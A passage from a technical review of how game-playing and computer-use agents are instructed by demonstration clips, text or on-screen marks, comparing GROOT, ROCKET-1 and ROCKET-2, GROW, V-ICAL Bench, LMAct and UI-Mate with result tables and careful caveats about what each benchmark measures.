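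| Carve a pumpkin | 48.3% | 57.8% | 16.6% | 25.8% |
| Mine obsidian | 42.0% | 57.2% | 4.2% | 8.2% |

Each figure comes from 500 or 1,000 attempts of up to ten seconds, many more attempts than in most tests of these agents. The paper reports an average improvement of 72% for GROOT, but this average is raised by a single task on which success rose from 1.2% to 7.4%. The median improvement is 34%, and about 20% in new conditions.

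For wood, the researchers also tuned goals from five different starting prompts. Every tuned goal did better than the best prompt a person had chosen, so on this task, at least, tuning made the choice of prompt much less important.

The policy was the same before and after, so it could already do better than the original prompt got it to do. But the improvement may overstate how much of a clip is lost in encoding, because the tuned goal also contains information that was never in the clip. A clip shows one player carving one pumpkin, while the 360 attempts also show what the agent tends to get wrong, and the goal can shift to compensate. Some of the improvement was specific to the worlds used for tuning, which would explain why it shrank elsewhere. The improvement could also understate the encoding loss, since the search may not have found the best goal.

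Even with the tuned goal, GROOT made a crafting table in fewer than 15% of attempts. Unless the search missed a much better goal, most of those failures come from the policy, and no clip would fix them. For obsidian, retraining all 86 million policy weights on the same attempts raised success to 62%, only five percentage points above the tuned goal. In new conditions, the fully retrained policy did worse than the tuned goal on all six tasks compared.

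The method still needs a way to judge the attempts. For every Minecraft task except climbing, the researchers ranked them by the game's rewards, which is the kind of scoring rule that a clip was supposed to replace. For climbing, people picked 40 good and 40 bad attempts, and the agent's TrueSkill rating rose from 24.8 to 26.0, which is within the uncertainty. The method also needs an agent that sometimes succeeds. Each new task requires another round of attempts, so the method makes most sense for tasks that the agent will repeat often. When a planning program used GROOT to craft items from scratch, tuned goals raised success on the hardest of five wood-related items from 37.8% to 64.9%.

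### Cutting recordings where the behaviour changes

Tuning corrects one goal at a time. *Open-World Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstrations* tries to improve all goals at once by changing how the training recordings are cut. For both GROOT and STEVE-1, the recordings were cut without regard to what the player was doing.

Suppose a segment contains 70 frames of chopping a tree followed by 58 frames of chasing a sheep. The encoder must encode both as one goal, and the policy must reproduce both from it. The goal then means something like "chop for three and a half seconds, then go after a sheep", which nobody is likely to want. It also probably lies close to the goal for chopping, so an agent prompted with a clip of pure chopping may be more likely to wander off.

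The new method, called skill boundary detection, uses VPT to find better places to cut. VPT predicts each action in a recording from the frames so far. While the player chops, "keep attacking" is a safe prediction. When the player suddenly turns towards a sheep, VPT will probably have given that action a low probability. The idea comes from a psychological theory that people perceive a new event when their predictions fail.

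If the last cut was at frame $s$, the method cuts at frame $t$ when

$$-\log P(a_t\mid o_{s:t})-\overline{L}_{s:t}>18,$$

where $\overline{L}_{s:t}$ is the average of the same error since the last cut. It then clears VPT's memory and continues. With natural logarithms, a difference of 18 means that the action was about 66 million times less likely than a typical recent one. If VPT usually gives the player's action a probability of 50%, a cut requires an action with a probability below eight in a billion.

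The researchers prove that errors rise when the player changes activity, assuming that players rarely switch, act predictably between switches, and mark each switch with an action that would be unlikely in the old activity. These assumptions don't always hold. Crafting involves no abrupt mouse movement, so the researchers also cut at events the game records, such as the player chopping the last of several logs in a row. In fights the method often produces many short pieces, presumably because players keep doing unexpected things.

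The method divided 68 million frames into about 130,000 pieces, averaging 523 frames, or 26 seconds, each. A 128-frame segment would therefore contain a boundary at most about a quarter of the time, so by the method's count, most of GROOT's original segments showed a single activity.

Even so, GROOT improved by an average of 63.7% over 12 tasks after retraining, with a median of about 40%. Its success rate rose from 26% to 54% at hunting sheep, from 71% to 93% at using a boat, and from 19% to 44% at finding and chopping a tree from a plain, but fell from 97% to 88% at placing torches.

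The researchers also tried each kind of cut separately. On their overall score, the original GROOT got 64.2, the version using only log events 87.4, the version using only prediction errors 91.8, and the one using both 93.3. The method can therefore work without the log, which web videos don't have. But they tested it only on the contractors' recordings, and processing five minutes of video takes about a minute on a graphics processor.

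Better cuts may not explain the whole improvement, because the retrained versions all learned from about 1,000 hours of early-game play, which suits the chosen tasks. The paper doesn't describe a GROOT trained on the same recordings with fixed cuts. For STEVE-1, which improved by 52.1%, the researchers say they replaced recordings of house building and diamond hunting with early-game play.

The 12 tasks also leave out tasks with several steps, where single-activity segments might do harm. An encoder that has mostly seen one activity at a time might represent a multi-step clip, such as the snow golem clip, worse than before. The researchers did test longer tasks, but a planning program chose a sequence of short tasks for the agent, so no single clip had to show the whole sequence.

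### Marking the object

Cleaner goals don't help someone who wants a particular sheep. The sheep in a clip from another world doesn't exist in the agent's world, so the goal can specify only a kind of animal, or perhaps a position such as "the one on the right". Recording the clip in the agent's own world may not help either, because GROOT trains with the clip and the policy using the same recording, and so never has to recognise an object from a different viewpoint.

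*ROCKET-1* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the clip with a mark on the agent's own screen. Each frame the policy receives has the three colour channels and a fourth that is 1 where the target appears and 0 elsewhere. A separate input specifies the type of interaction, such as mining, killing or approaching.

The training data comes from the contractors' recordings. Just before a player breaks a block or hits an animal, the target is usually in the middle of the screen. Meta's video-tracking program, SAM-2, outlines it there and follows it backwards through the earlier frames. This is hindsight relabelling again, with the object the player acted on as the goal. Training also hides the marks 75% of the time, so the policy learns to remember its target.

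The researchers compared ROCKET-1 directly with GROOT on 12 tasks in which the choice of object or place matters. In one of them, two pens contain sheep, and killing a sheep in the left-hand pen counts as a failure. These are the percentages of successful attempts, out of 32 per task:

| | VPT, no instruction | STEVE-1, text | GROOT, clip | ROCKET-1, marks from a model | ROCKET-1, marks from a person |
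|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the sheep in the right-hand pen | 13 | 0 | 9 | 91 | 94 |
| Mine the emerald | 0 | 0 | 0 | 78 | 91 |
| Put the oak door on the diamond block | 0 | 0 | 0 | 91 | 97 |
| All 12 tasks | 7 | 19 | 9 | 82 | 95 |

GROOT succeeded in about 36 of 384 attempts, and 15 of those successes were in a single tool task. VPT succeeded in about 27 without any instruction, so the clips conveyed almost nothing about what these tasks required.

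The comparison favours ROCKET-1 because the person could mark a new target at any point in the attempt, whereas GROOT normally gets its clip once. The paper also doesn't describe GROOT's clips. But ROCKET-1 still averaged 82% when the marks came from Molmo, a model given only a fixed description of each task, so the gap doesn't depend on a skilled person guiding the agent.

ROCKET-1's marks quickly go out of date because the target moves across the screen whenever the agent turns. When Molmo marked the target only every 30 frames and nothing tracked it in between, the agent never killed the right sheep. Using the largest version of SAM-2 to track it between marks raised success to 91% but slowed the agent to 2.4 frames a second, while the game runs at 20. A person also can't mark something that isn't on the agent's screen.

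*ROCKET-2* (Cai, Mu and colleagues, 2025) lets a person mark the target in a picture taken from a different viewpoint than the agent's. In one example, the person can see a house and a hay bale behind it, while the agent stands on the other side and sees only the house. The person marks the bale, and the agent walks around the house and finds the bale.

ROCKET-2 trains on the same kind of recordings, where SAM-2 has outlined one object in many frames. Any of these frames can serve as the goal picture for the whole recording, so the agent has to recognize the same object from different angles, much as Duan and colleagues' robot had to recognize the same task in two demonstrations. Training the agent only to clone the player's actions wasn't enough to teach this, and gave an average success rate of 65% on three test tasks. The rate rose to 71% when the network also had to predict whether the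 target was visible, and to 94% when it had to predict where the target was on the screen.

ROCKET-2 matched or beat ROCKET-1's best success rates on most tasks while running three to six times as fast. GROOT's success rate stayed below 20% on most of them. ROCKET-2 sometimes stops one step short. It also sometimes loses track of distant targets because it was trained with a memory of only 128 frames.

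The researchers also gave ROCKET-2 pictures from other worlds. Given an aerial picture of a marked house, it explored and found a similar house. Given a picture of a player building a bridge, it first stacked blocks under itself and then built sideways, but didn't finish a proper bridge. These are single examples without success rates, but they suggest that a mark from another world indicates a kind of thing rather than a particular one, much as a clip does.

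### Clips against text and marks

Many newer Minecraft agents start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text, and take written instructions. *GROW* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses short instructions such as "mine iron ore". To label the contractors' recordings, the researchers searched them for changes in the player's inventory. If iron ore appears there, they label the play leading up to it "mine iron ore".

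This weakens one of the original arguments for clips, that training on text requires people to describe the recordings. The game's log can provide the labels instead, as long as the task ends in an event that the game records. The log has no entry for staying at the same depth while mining or for building an archway.

After this training, Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning on eight tasks, with a program that checked for success. They then tested the agent on more than 800:

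| Success rate | STEVE-1 | ROCKET-1 | Game-TARS (2025) | GROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and mining blocks | 8.0% | 18.9% | 50.4% | 59.6% |
| Crafting and smelting | 3.2% | 0% | 39.1% | 68.4% |
| Combat | 3.9% | 27.9% | 38.1% | 49.0% |

The table in *GROW* doesn't include GROOT, and the results are weak evidence about how well text works for giving instructions. On crafting and smelting tasks that weren't part of the reinforcement learning, the same agent's score rose from 21.3% to 68.2% with no change in its instructions, so most of that difference must come from how well it plays. GROOT-2 offers a fairer comparison because its single policy accepts both clips and text, and in Minecraft it did about equally well with either.

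Text is better than a clip for specifying one thing among several that look alike or appear together. A clip recorded underground may show coal, iron and stone, while the instruction "mine iron ore" makes clear which one the user wants. A mark, which Seo and Yoon's agent also uses, is even better than text for choosing between two sheep. Clips are also poorly suited to conveying a number or a stopping point, such as when the user wants exactly three logs.

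Clips have the advantage when it matters how a task is done. Text can describe digging three blocks down and filling one, but the agent must have learned which movements those words refer to. A marked object and an interaction type can't express the order of the steps. To make and mine obsidian, ROCKET-1 relied on GPT-4o to plan the steps of fetching water, pouring it on lava and switching to a pickaxe. This worked in half of the attempts, in a test where earlier agents never succeeded, but the plan came from GPT-4o's existing knowledge of Minecraft. Someone with an unusual building method would still have to explain it to the planner, but could record it for GROOT.

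In *ROCKET-1*, Cai and colleagues, who earlier built GROOT, call reference videos expressive but ambiguous. They warn that an agent may interpret a video differently from the person who supplied it, which they consider a safety concern. ROCKET-1 reduces that risk by limiting the user to specifying a target and one of a handful of interaction types. This leaves much less to misunderstand, but a user who wants a snow golem has to list each block.

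## Video demonstrations given to general multimodal models

A general multimodal model might be able to watch the snow golem clip and work out the list of blocks for itself. Models of this kind are trained on text, pictures and often video, and they answer in words. Someone who wants to use one as a game-playing agent puts the clip's frames into its context, which is all the material the model receives before it answers, along with the current screen and a list of possible actions. The model names an action, a program carries it out, and the next screen goes into the context as well:

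$$a_t \sim p(a\mid w,\, c,\, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

Here $w$ is the written part of the prompt and $c$ is the clip's frames. The model's weights stay fixed, so it can learn the task only from its context, which is why researchers call this in-context learning.

GROOT's policy gets a single embedding of the clip from an encoder trained to represent clips as instructions. A general multimodal model can draw on any frame of the clip at every step, but it hasn't been trained to treat a clip as an instruction.

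### Captioned clips in 37 simple environments

In *V-ICAL Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 general models in this way on 342 tasks. (This is Ziqian Fan, not the Fan of *MineDojo*.) The tasks come from 37 simple environments, none of them Minecraft. They include 19 Atari games, several grid mazes, Tetris, Flappy Bird, and CartPole, in which the player keeps a pole upright by pushing the cart it stands on.

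Each task comes with one to four clips, sampled at one frame per second. The clips for a task total 10 to 80 frames, with a median of 45. A caption under each frame gives the action that led to it, and the last frame has a label such as "Victory" or "Time Out". The model also gets the game's name, a step limit and brief rules that cover only what the clips can't show, such as hidden scoring.

For about half of the tasks, the researchers replayed recorded human moves before handing control to the model. In the submarine game Seaquest, for example, one task begins underwater with a threat approaching from the left. The game advances only after the model answers, and the model never sees its score.

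One maze task requires the player to fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a box in the next room. ByteDance's model Seed-2.1-Pro did this in 17 steps. It put the key down before walking through the door, and several of its written explanations referred to the winning run in the demonstration video.

Fan and colleagues scored progress on each task from 0 to 100. They averaged the scores within each environment first, so that a game with 25 tasks counts no more than a game with five. Three people per environment played under the same conditions, with the same clips:

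| | All tasks | Current frame is enough | Earlier frames needed | Static environment | Environment changes by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human players | 83.6 | 99.0 | 81.8 | 98.1 | 78.3 |
| Seed-2.1-Pro | 54.4 | 68.9 | 52.7 | 74.3 | 47.0 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 49.5 | 67.1 | 47.3 | 77.2 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 46.7 | 82.5 | 42.4 | 68.3 | 38.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.8 | 46.1 | 33.5 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
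| Random actions | 14.0 | 5.6 | 15.0 | 8.4 | 16.1 |

Seed-2.1-Pro had the highest score of the 19 models, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest of those with public weights. Every model did worse when it had to remember earlier frames. The strongest models also did much worse in environments that change by themselves, for instance where enemies keep moving. Random play scored higher on both groups of tasks than on the others, so stricter scoring can't explain the drop. People's scores also fell, but by a smaller proportion.

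### How much the clips added

The score of 54.4 doesn't measure how much Seed-2.1-Pro learned from the clips. Many of the games are well known, and the prompt names them. To isolate the clips' contribution, Fan and colleagues ran four models with and without them. They did this once with the brief rules and once with detailed ones, in which experts had described the picture, the game's mechanics and good strategies:

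| | Brief rules, no clips | Brief rules, clips | Change | Detailed rules, no clips | Detailed rules, clips | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 29.9 | 37.0 | +7.1 | 37.2 | 37.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 44.8 | 49.5 | +4.7 | 46.8 | 48.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 30.7 | 32.5 | +1.8 | 34.2 | 33.9 | −0.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 41.2 | 39.6 | −1.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 | +0.5 |

With brief rules, the clips added three points on average. Gemini-3.6-Flash scored 30.8 points above random play without the clips and 35.5 points above it with them, so about 87% of its lead didn't come from the clips. Seed-2.1-Pro wasn't one of the four models, so its gain from the clips is unknown.

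With detailed rules, the average gain from the clips fell to about half a point. For three of the four models, detailed rules without clips worked at least as well as brief rules with clips. So in these games, the clips mostly gave the models information that an expert could also write down. This may not hold for movements that are hard to describe.

The clips look less helpful when measured by the share of tasks passed. With brief rules, this share rose by five percentage points for Gemini-3.6-Flash and Seed-2.0-Lite, but fell by four for Gemini-3-Flash and by six for Qwen3.5, even though Qwen3.5's score went up. If each model made one attempt per task, chance alone could produce differences of about seven points. The clips' effect on passing is therefore uncertain for all four models.

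The wording of the prompt also limits what the comparison can show about intent. The prompt describes the clips as "NOT necessarily good or optimal play", included only to help the model understand how the game works. This caveat makes sense because a clip can end in defeat. Each task also has a fixed condition for success, which doesn't depend on what the player in the clip was trying to do. GROOT, by contrast, has only its clip to indicate the task. V-ICAL therefore mainly tests whether a model can learn about a game by watching it, and only partly whether it can tell what the person who supplied the clip wants.

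### Rules carry over better than strategies

Fan and colleagues also examined what three of the models did with the information in the clips. They distinguished rules, such as what kills the player, from strategies, such as when to move or which target to attack first. They counted information as carried over only if the model picked it up and used it at the right moments.

Another multimodal model judged all 1,026 attempts without being told which model had played. It also identified the earliest stage at which something went seriously wrong. These are percentages of attempts, averaged over the 37 environments:

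| | Seed-2.1-Pro | Gemini-3.6-Flash | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules carried over | 77.3 | 84.3 | 70.0 |
| Strategies carried over | 31.7 | 29.0 | 14.4 |
| **Earliest serious failure** | | | |
| Learning from the clips | 10.8 | 2.7 | 14.4 |
| Reading the current screen | 27.6 | 24.1 | 44.6 |
| Planning | 21.5 | 40.9 | 24.3 |
| Submitting the planned action | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| None | 40.1 | 30.6 | 15.9 |

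The auditing model appears to belong to the same Seed family as one of the models it judged. However, people who checked 333 of the attempts without seeing its verdicts reached the same verdict on 95% of them, and agreement was about the same for all three models.

Seed-2.1-Pro failed to carry over the strategy in 68.3% of attempts, but according to the audit, a failure to learn from the clips was the cause in only 10.8% of attempts. When the model failed, it usually seems to have understood the idea but then misread the screen or planned badly.

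In CliffWalking, for instance, the player has to walk along the edge of a cliff until they are directly above the goal and then step down. In one attempt, an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote that it had reached the right column and was following the strategy in the example, but it was one column short and stepped off the cliff.

The audit probably understates how often learning fails, because its instructions were not to blame this stage merely because the model hadn't put the knowledge into words. Fan and colleagues also point out that a rule can count as carried over even if the model knew it before seeing the clip. A model that has read about Tetris doesn't need a video to know that full rows disappear. The 77.3% therefore measures how often Seed-2.1-Pro played by the demonstrated rules, whether it learned them from the video or already knew them.

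The human checkers also recorded how strategies failed. The model used the strategy correctly in 92 of the 333 attempts and missed it or applied too little of it in 218. Only 23 attempts showed mechanical imitation, Cai and colleagues' term for copying the clip's actions or timing in a situation where they don't fit.

### When a clip makes the agent worse

In CartPole, models without clips could balance the pole using what they already knew about physics. With clips, they sometimes misjudged which way the pole was leaning and pushed the cart in the wrong direction. The clips were more useful in Acrobot, where the player must swing up a two-part arm by driving only the middle joint. Few people have an intuition for how such an arm moves, and models without clips often got its physics wrong. Fan and colleagues conclude that a clip helps when it fills a gap in the model's knowledge, and does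 harm when the model's mistakes in reading the images outweigh what it learns from them.

The problem was different in navigation. In Heist, a maze game with locked doors, and in a maze of several rooms, models given clips were more likely to treat a failed action as successful and carry on, even though the next picture showed that it had failed. Models without clips detected failures more reliably and changed course.

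One possible cause is that the context then contains dozens of similar pictures in which the same action did work. The researchers evidently saw a risk of confusion, because they warn the model in the prompt not to mistake the clips for the current game. They base their account on records of attempts, which can show that this happens but not that the extra pictures cause it.

### Up to 512 demonstrations

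*LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether many demonstrations help more than a few. It covered eight models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Most of the models received from zero to 512 complete games by an expert player, filling up to a million tokens of context (a token is a word fragment or a piece of a picture). The prompt didn't describe the task. The models had to play chess, tic-tac-toe and the Atari game Phoenix, solve small crosswords, find a target on a grid, and make a simulated cheetah run.

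The number of demonstrations usually made little difference. But the Gemini models got steadily better with more demonstrations at finding the target on the grid when they received its position as coordinates, and o1-mini and o1-preview reached expert level at tic-tac-toe with 256 demonstrations. With the cheetah, most models improved after one or two demonstrations and got worse after more, a decline that Ruoss and colleagues call in-context interference. The models still produced valid actions, but chose worse ones.

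In Phoenix, no model did better than random play. The player has to release the fire button before shooting again, and the models tended to keep repeating the same action, so they rarely fired. Each demonstration lasted 100 steps, about six seconds of play, close to the length of a GROOT clip. GPT-4o and o1 could fit only one demonstration into their context.

Newer models do better at shooting games. On V-ICAL's shooting games, Seed-2.1-Pro scored 43.3, compared with 19.1 for random play and 76.4 for people. Those games don't include Phoenix, and the two tests advance the game differently, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

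Ruoss and colleagues also ran a control in which the model had to play the exact episode it had just been shown. Every model except o1-mini did well, so these models could find the right actions in the context and copy them. They lacked the ability to adapt a demonstration to a new starting position. Duan and colleagues trained this ability with paired demonstrations.

Ruoss and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models failed to understand the task from demonstrations or couldn't use such a long context well. V-ICAL used far shorter contexts and stronger models, and most strategies still didn't transfer, so context length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

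### UI-Mate: a recording turned into written steps

*UI-Mate* (Tencent Hy Frontier Team, 2026) describes an agent that does get training in how to use demonstrations. It operates ordinary computer programs from screenshots, with a mouse and keyboard, and its 27-billion-parameter version started from a general model, Qwen3.6-27B. It doesn't receive the recording as video. Instead, the system converts it into written instructions:

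1. A recorder saves every mouse and keyboard action, with a screenshot before and after.
2. A vision-language model describes each action, its purpose and how to recognise the thing the person clicked on.
3. The system divides the recording into subtasks. Each has a goal and a sign of completion that the agent can check on the screen.
4. During a new task, the agent sees a checklist of all the subtasks but detailed steps only for the current one. When the screen shows the sign of completion, the agent reports the subtask as finished and gets the next set of steps.

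For example, the system split a recording of 323 actions in Godot, a program for making games, into seven subtasks. In one, the agent has to make a character's bullets appear in the game. The instructions contain no screen coordinates, so the agent can't just replay the clicks.

The Tencent team took further measures against copying. During training, they left out minor actions such as scrolling, so the agent had to work them out from the screen. They also included examples in which the demonstration partly conflicted with the screen or was irrelevant to it. GROOT's training includes no such conflicts.

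The team compared the agent with and without one demonstration per task:

| | Runs per task | Without demonstration | With demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 very long tasks, mostly in Godot: average score | 5 | 76.8% | 81.2% |
| 30 desktop tasks from OSWorld: average score | 5 | 40.3% | 65.8% |
| 33 office tasks: average progress | 3 | 67.9% | 81.1% |
| The same 33 tasks: fully completed | 3 | 17.2% | 35.4% |

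These gains are much larger than V-ICAL's, but the demonstrations were easier to use because each one showed the exact task that the agent then had to do. For the office tasks, the demonstration came from a stronger agent that had succeeded. The team also picked the 30 desktop tasks because their agent had failed them and a stronger agent could solve them, which left a lot of room for improvement. But the demonstration lowered the score on four of the 30. On the ten very long tasks, the agent with demonstrations also received online tutorials, so the recordings may not account for all of that improvement.

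In one Godot task, the agent had to choose which bullet a character fires, but the instruction didn't specify whether to change the character's reusable template or one copy of the character in a level. The two operations look almost identical on the screen. Without the demonstration, the agent found the right file but attached it to one copy in one level. The recording showed a person opening the template and changing that, and the agent did the same when given the recording.

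The demonstrations also helped the agent recognise when it wasn't finished. Many of the office tasks repeat the same steps for several items, and without a demonstration the agent often stopped partway through. Demonstrations increased the length of its average attempt from 173 to 216 steps.

A demonstration of a related task is closer to what someone wants from a Minecraft clip recorded in another world. The Tencent team recorded 45 such demonstrations but reports only a pilot with ten. These helped overall after the team repeated the demonstrated section to match the number of items in the new task, but *UI-Mate* describes the results as too unstable to support a main claim. Repeating the section also told the agent how many repetitions the task needed, which a user who records one example may expect it to work out.

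### From these tests to a Minecraft agent

The models' trouble with reading the screen and planning probably carries over to Minecraft. The game changes by itself and often requires players to remember what is behind them, and V-ICAL's models did worst under those conditions. Minecraft's first-person view may add to the difficulty. Fan and colleagues considered more than 20 environments from MiniWorld and ViZDoom, two collections of first-person 3D games, but included none of them. Understanding the clip better wouldn't fix these problems or GROOT's mix-ups between buckets.

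A general model would also be too slow to press the keys itself. UI-Mate's 27-billion-parameter version takes two to five seconds per step on a machine with eight graphics processors. Minecraft runs through 40 to 100 frames in that time, whereas V-ICAL's games do not advance until the model responds. It would be more practical for the general model to turn the clip into written steps and for a fast policy to press the keys, much as GPT-4o planned for ROCKET-1.

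For the snow golem, the steps could be to place one block of snow, place another on top and add the carved pumpkin. The model could check the result of each step on the screen, which would give the agent a record of its progress that GROOT's fixed embedding doesn't provide. But the policy would receive only the details that the model put into words. If the model summarised a mining clip as "dig for diamonds", the policy would get no instruction to stay at the same depth.

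The clips would also need different preparation. At V-ICAL's rate of one frame a second, the 6.4-second golem clip would shrink to six or seven frames, and a STEVE-1 clip to one. A model could easily miss the moment when the player places the second block of snow. An inverse dynamics model would also have to supply the captions naming the player's actions.

Some of these results depend on how the models were trained, so they are weak evidence about GROOT. V-ICAL's models rarely copied a clip blindly, but they had not been trained to reproduce the actions in a recording. GROOT is trained to do exactly that, so it could still imitate clips mechanically. V-ICAL's clips helped its models only a little, but clips may help GROOT more because it has no written rules to rely on. *LMAct*'s finding that extra demonstrations seldom help applies to demonstrations in the context, not to training data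 like GROOT-2's.

General models may have an advantage in guessing what a person wants, because training on human writing gives them many of the shared assumptions about people that Armstrong and Mindermann found necessary for this. Given a clip of a player tunnelling to a diamond, a model would probably infer that the task is to get the diamond, not to repeat the same key presses. V-ICAL's tasks have fixed aims, so its results can't confirm this. A direct test would start a model twice in the same Minecraft world, first with a clip of someone building a golem and then with a clip of someone stacking the same snow into a pillar.
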